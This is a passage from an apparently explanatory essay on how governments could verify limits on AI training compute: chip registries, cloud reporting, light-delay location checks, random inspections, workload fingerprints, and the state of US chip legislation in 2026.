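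| H100s monitored | Chip-hours in 90 days | Limit for a 10^26 run | Limit for a 10^25 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 216 million | 32% | 3.2% |
| 1 million | 2.16 billion | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 20 million | 43.2 billion | 0.16% | 0.016% |

A single data centre could meet these limits with fairly good records, but a count of the world's chips would have to be far more accurate than any estimate so far. At Epoch AI's median estimate, the smuggled chips in China alone could complete about 20 runs of 10^26 operations in 90 days.

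### Registering chips

A chip registry would record each chip at the factory, and owners would update the entry whenever they sold, moved or scrapped the chip. Officials would then know how many chips of each model exist, who owns them and where they should be. They would no longer need to guess Nvidia's prices or when Broadcom switched to a new TPU, and they could subtract retired chips.

The registry would have tens of millions of entries, which is manageable, since the United States alone registers more than 280 million vehicles. Keeping it accurate would be harder, because if a smuggler takes a chip to another country and nobody reports it, the entry still shows the old address. But a registry would make it routine to trace a chip by its serial number, as Gigabyte did with the servers found in Shanghai, and it would give inspectors a list to check against.

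### Reports from owners and cloud companies

Governments could also require owners to report large clusters. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did this for any data centre whose connected chips could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. Owners had to disclose each cluster's location and total computing power. Developers also had to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations.

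Such reports would cover the sites that analysts can't find from above. A false report about a large site would be risky, because officials could check it against permits, electricity bills and satellite images. Smaller sites would be easier to leave out.

Reports from owners don't identify the users, who often rent. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers are, as banks do. They already measure chip-hours for billing, so they could also report anyone who uses a very large number. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $110 million at the $1.60 an hour that OpenAI seems to pay for each H100-equivalent. Few customers spend that much in a quarter, so a provider would need to examine only a few accounts closely.

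These checks would help most with Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, the least certain part of ChinaTalk's estimate. They would miss developers who own their chips, and a customer could split its work among several providers so that none saw the total. Detecting that would require someone to combine the providers' reports.

### Measuring distance with light

A location check sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

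maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

For example, suppose the registry lists a chip in Johor, Malaysia, and a trusted server across the strait in Singapore gets the chip's reply in 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server, because signals can't travel faster than light. It can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Signals mostly travel through optical fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the true limits are tighter.

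A slow reply proves much less. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds could come from a chip up to 6,000 kilometres away, or from one in Johor on a congested network. The method can confirm that a chip is near a server but can't show where a missing chip has gone. It also needs servers close to the sites it checks. To rule out a location 150 kilometres away, the server must get a reply within a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to prepare it.

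The chip must also prove its identity, or a computer nearby could answer for it. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can prove theirs by signing messages with a built-in secret key. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that delay-based checks have already worked in demonstrations on H100s. A chip with no internet connection can't reply, but officials would then know which owner to visit.

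### Inspection

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 registered chips are missing, an inspector who asks to see 300 chips chosen at random from the registry has a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. Larger gaps can be found with much smaller samples. At Megaspeed, where more than a third of the imported chips were missing, a random check of ten would have had a 99% chance of revealing the problem.

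Checking registered chips can't reveal unregistered ones, so inspectors would also have to pick racks at random and compare their contents with the register. Each visit would show only what a site contains that day. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises a US bill for requiring only "periodic" audits, because owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at random times or with very little notice.

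### Checking the work

A correct count of the chips at a site doesn't show whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model in its memory, and developers would keep training logs like those used in proof-of-learning. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from randomly chosen chips and re-run short parts of the logged training to see whether it accounts for them.

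The fingerprints would close a gap in proof-of-learning, because the chips used for a training run would record it even if the developer left the run out of its log.

Random selection would also keep the cost of inspections down. A secret run of 10^26 operations would use 0.16% of the 43 billion chip-hours that 20 million H100s provide in about 90 days. If inspectors picked about 1,900 of those chip-hours at random, they would have a 95% chance of including at least one from the secret run. If their test recognised only one false record in ten, they would need about 19,000 to have the same chance of detecting the run. Either sample would be affordable, but the method works only if every chip is in the registry and its owner can't alter its records.

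Developers will not want a foreign government to see their data or models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests re-running the work in a data centre that all parties trust to keep secrets. Alternatively, a security module attached to the chip could compare the chip's memory with the declared work and reveal only whether they match.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent kinds of check, so that a treaty wouldn't depend on any one of them. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. Most of the technology has yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

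The most detailed recent proposal asks less of the hardware and more of auditors. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to do the following:

1. Log every job, with its user, the type of chip and the hours it took.
2. Convert the hours to a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent.
3. Classify the jobs by purpose, and estimate how much compute was idle.
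4. Publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor verify them.

In Dean and Larsen's invented example, a company uses 64% of its compute on research to make its models more capable and 19% on serving customers. Estimates from sales and satellite images can't provide these figures. Dean and Larsen suggest slowing AI development by moving compute from this research to serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on such research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

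They admit that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's compute, the error is still large, because a company at the 15% cap could actually be using 21%. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, 6% would have been about 104,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete three runs of 10^26 operations each in 90 days.

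### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already sold chips that could detect a particular kind of work and slow it down. In February 2021, when miners were buying up graphics cards, it released a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that detected Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia later added the limiter to other cards, hoping to leave more of them for gamers.

Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limiter from the RTX 3060. Independent programmers then found ways to recover part of the lost mining speed on the later cards, and by mid-2022 they had recovered all of it. Nvidia dropped the limiter after Ethereum mining ended that September.

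Ethereum mining was easy for a chip to recognise because every miner ran the same algorithm, which used memory in a distinctive way. AI training varies much more and has a lot in common with inference, so it would be harder to recognise. A government with a secret project would also have more to gain from defeating the feature than a miner did.

But Nvidia's limiter had to work without other safeguards, on cards in strangers' homes and warehouses. Tamper-evident seals and site inspections could back up a monitoring feature. The feature also wouldn't have to slow the chip down, so honest owners would have little reason to remove it.

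### Law and practice in December 2026

The United States had a reporting requirement under President Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule to make the reports regular. In January 2024, the department had also proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models, but it had not adopted that rule when Biden left office.

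The EU and California laws set compute thresholds but rely on developers to count their own operations. A developer must notify the European Commission when a model reaches 10^25 operations. Neither law creates a registry of chips that officials could use to find a developer that doesn't report.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would go furthest towards monitoring chips. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the original version would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days. It would also have ordered a one-year study of further measures, including ways to verify workloads, and the government could have made those measures compulsory within another two years.

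The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a weaker version in March 2026. The text Rehman quotes gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and lets the department choose which one. On-site audits would qualify. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that a statement from the company could also qualify, though officials would learn little more from that than they could by asking the company.

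*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), published by Senator Banks's office in July, reported that the bill was due to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Lawmakers were still negotiating in mid-November and expected a final text in December. Even if the act passes, it will cover only chips that leave the United States, and most AI compute is inside the country. The act is meant to stop smuggling, and officials would not learn from it how much compute any American developer uses.

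Nvidia already offers something similar as an option. In December 2025 it announced software that data-centre operators can install to keep track of their chips. The software can estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. It could help an honest owner find missing hardware, but a smuggler wouldn't install it.

Several recent proposals to slow AI development depend on verification but specify few measurements. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,300 eventually signed it. The request doesn't mention chips or compute, and IFP notes that it could cover many different policies.

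IFP recommends that the government and industry jointly build a fully verifiable data centre, that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without the other side's help, and that the Commerce Department track sales of American chips. Doing this without naming a partner makes sense because a treaty may never come, and the testing would be useful with or without one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved away from the idea of limiting compute. In June he proposed compulsory outside testing for models above a compute threshold, according to the summary *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with employee-like access, which he described as the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

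In November, Amodei turned these ideas into five principles for legislation (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He had earlier considered limiting the compute used for research, but now prefers to block models that reach dangerous capabilities without adequate safeguards (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). He also supports the Chip Security Act (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Anthropic's plan therefore includes tracking exported chips and inspecting companies, but not measuring AI compute in general.

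*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary September agreement in which six companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Auditors could check compute records under such an agreement if the companies chose to show them.

### Objections and replies

Privacy is a serious objection to some of these measures but a weak one to others. A location check reveals how far away a chip is but nothing about its work. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, argues that such checks wouldn't enable government surveillance. Workload records are much more sensitive because they could expose a company's research or its customers' conversations. Dean and Larsen's logs would omit text from customers who were promised it wouldn't be stored, which protects those customers but gives auditors less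 to check. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing, which would keep most people and universities out of the system.

Any feature that lets a chip communicate with an outside authority may also give attackers a way in. Foreign buyers worry that the same feature could be used to switch off their chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, which the company denied. A location check only requires the chip to sign and return a message, so designers could leave out any means of disabling the chip and let buyers examine the code. That would probably reassure a cloud company more than a rival government, which might accept only devices that both sides helped build.

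The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main trade group, has called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that the company's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking. According to Newsroom America, they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account. The demonstrations on H100s support Foster on feasibility, but they don't show how reliable the checks would be on millions of chips whose owners had reason to interfere.

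Location checks should be cheap, since each takes one short message. Inspections and audits cost more, but a few hundred spot checks are a small expense for a site whose chips cost billions of dollars. Lost sales could matter more than the cost of checks if buyers who dislike monitoring switch to Chinese chips. The CAIS Action Fund expects sales to rise instead, because officials who could check where chips went could approve more exports. That depends on officials relaxing the limits, which the bill's supporters can't promise.

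Chips already in use could support banned runs even after they became a small share of the total. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold before a new rule will make up only 16% of all chips two years later. But that would still be tens of millions of H100-equivalents without the new features, and a banned run needs only 32,000. Owners could add location checks to some of these chips with a software update. For the rest, officials would have to rely on registration and inspection until those chips wore out, which could take years.

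American law can't require Huawei to register its chips. The chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, could in principle complete 27 training runs of 10^26 operations each every 90 days. Inspectors could enter Chinese factories only under an agreement with China, which would presumably want the same access to TSMC and American data centres. Without an agreement, the United States could still estimate Chinese output from memory chips and wafers, but not closely enough to verify a limit on training. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a real slowdown would require developers in several countries to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

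A developer could also spread its training over many sites. Biden's order would have missed this because its threshold applied to each data centre separately, and four sites with 20,000 H100s each would all have been below it. Officials could fix this by adding up all the computing power a company owns or rents. Spreading the work doesn't help a developer evade random checks of chip-hours, since the run uses at least as many chip-hours as it would at one site, and usually more because connections between sites are slow.

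Improvements in efficiency are the most basic difficulty. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) supports thresholds because regulators can estimate training compute in advance and verify it afterwards. But it warns that compute is an imprecise indicator of how harmful a model may be, and that better algorithms can weaken the link between the two. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 10^25, and doing so in 90 days would require 3,600 H100s instead of 32,000.

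If the world's stock of chips also grew 2.5-fold a year, that run's share of all chip-hours would fall from 0.16% to 0.003%, and no register could be complete enough to rule it out. Random checks would work better, since checking about 105,000 randomly chosen chip-hours would still give a 95% chance of including part of the run. However, the test would have to distinguish the run from a vast number of legitimate jobs of the same size.

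Under Amodei's capability thresholds, regulators wouldn't have to choose a number of operations as a cutoff, but they could only test models they know about. They would still need a way to find a developer that trained a powerful model and didn't submit it for testing. Checking for large, undeclared uses of compute is one of the few ways available.
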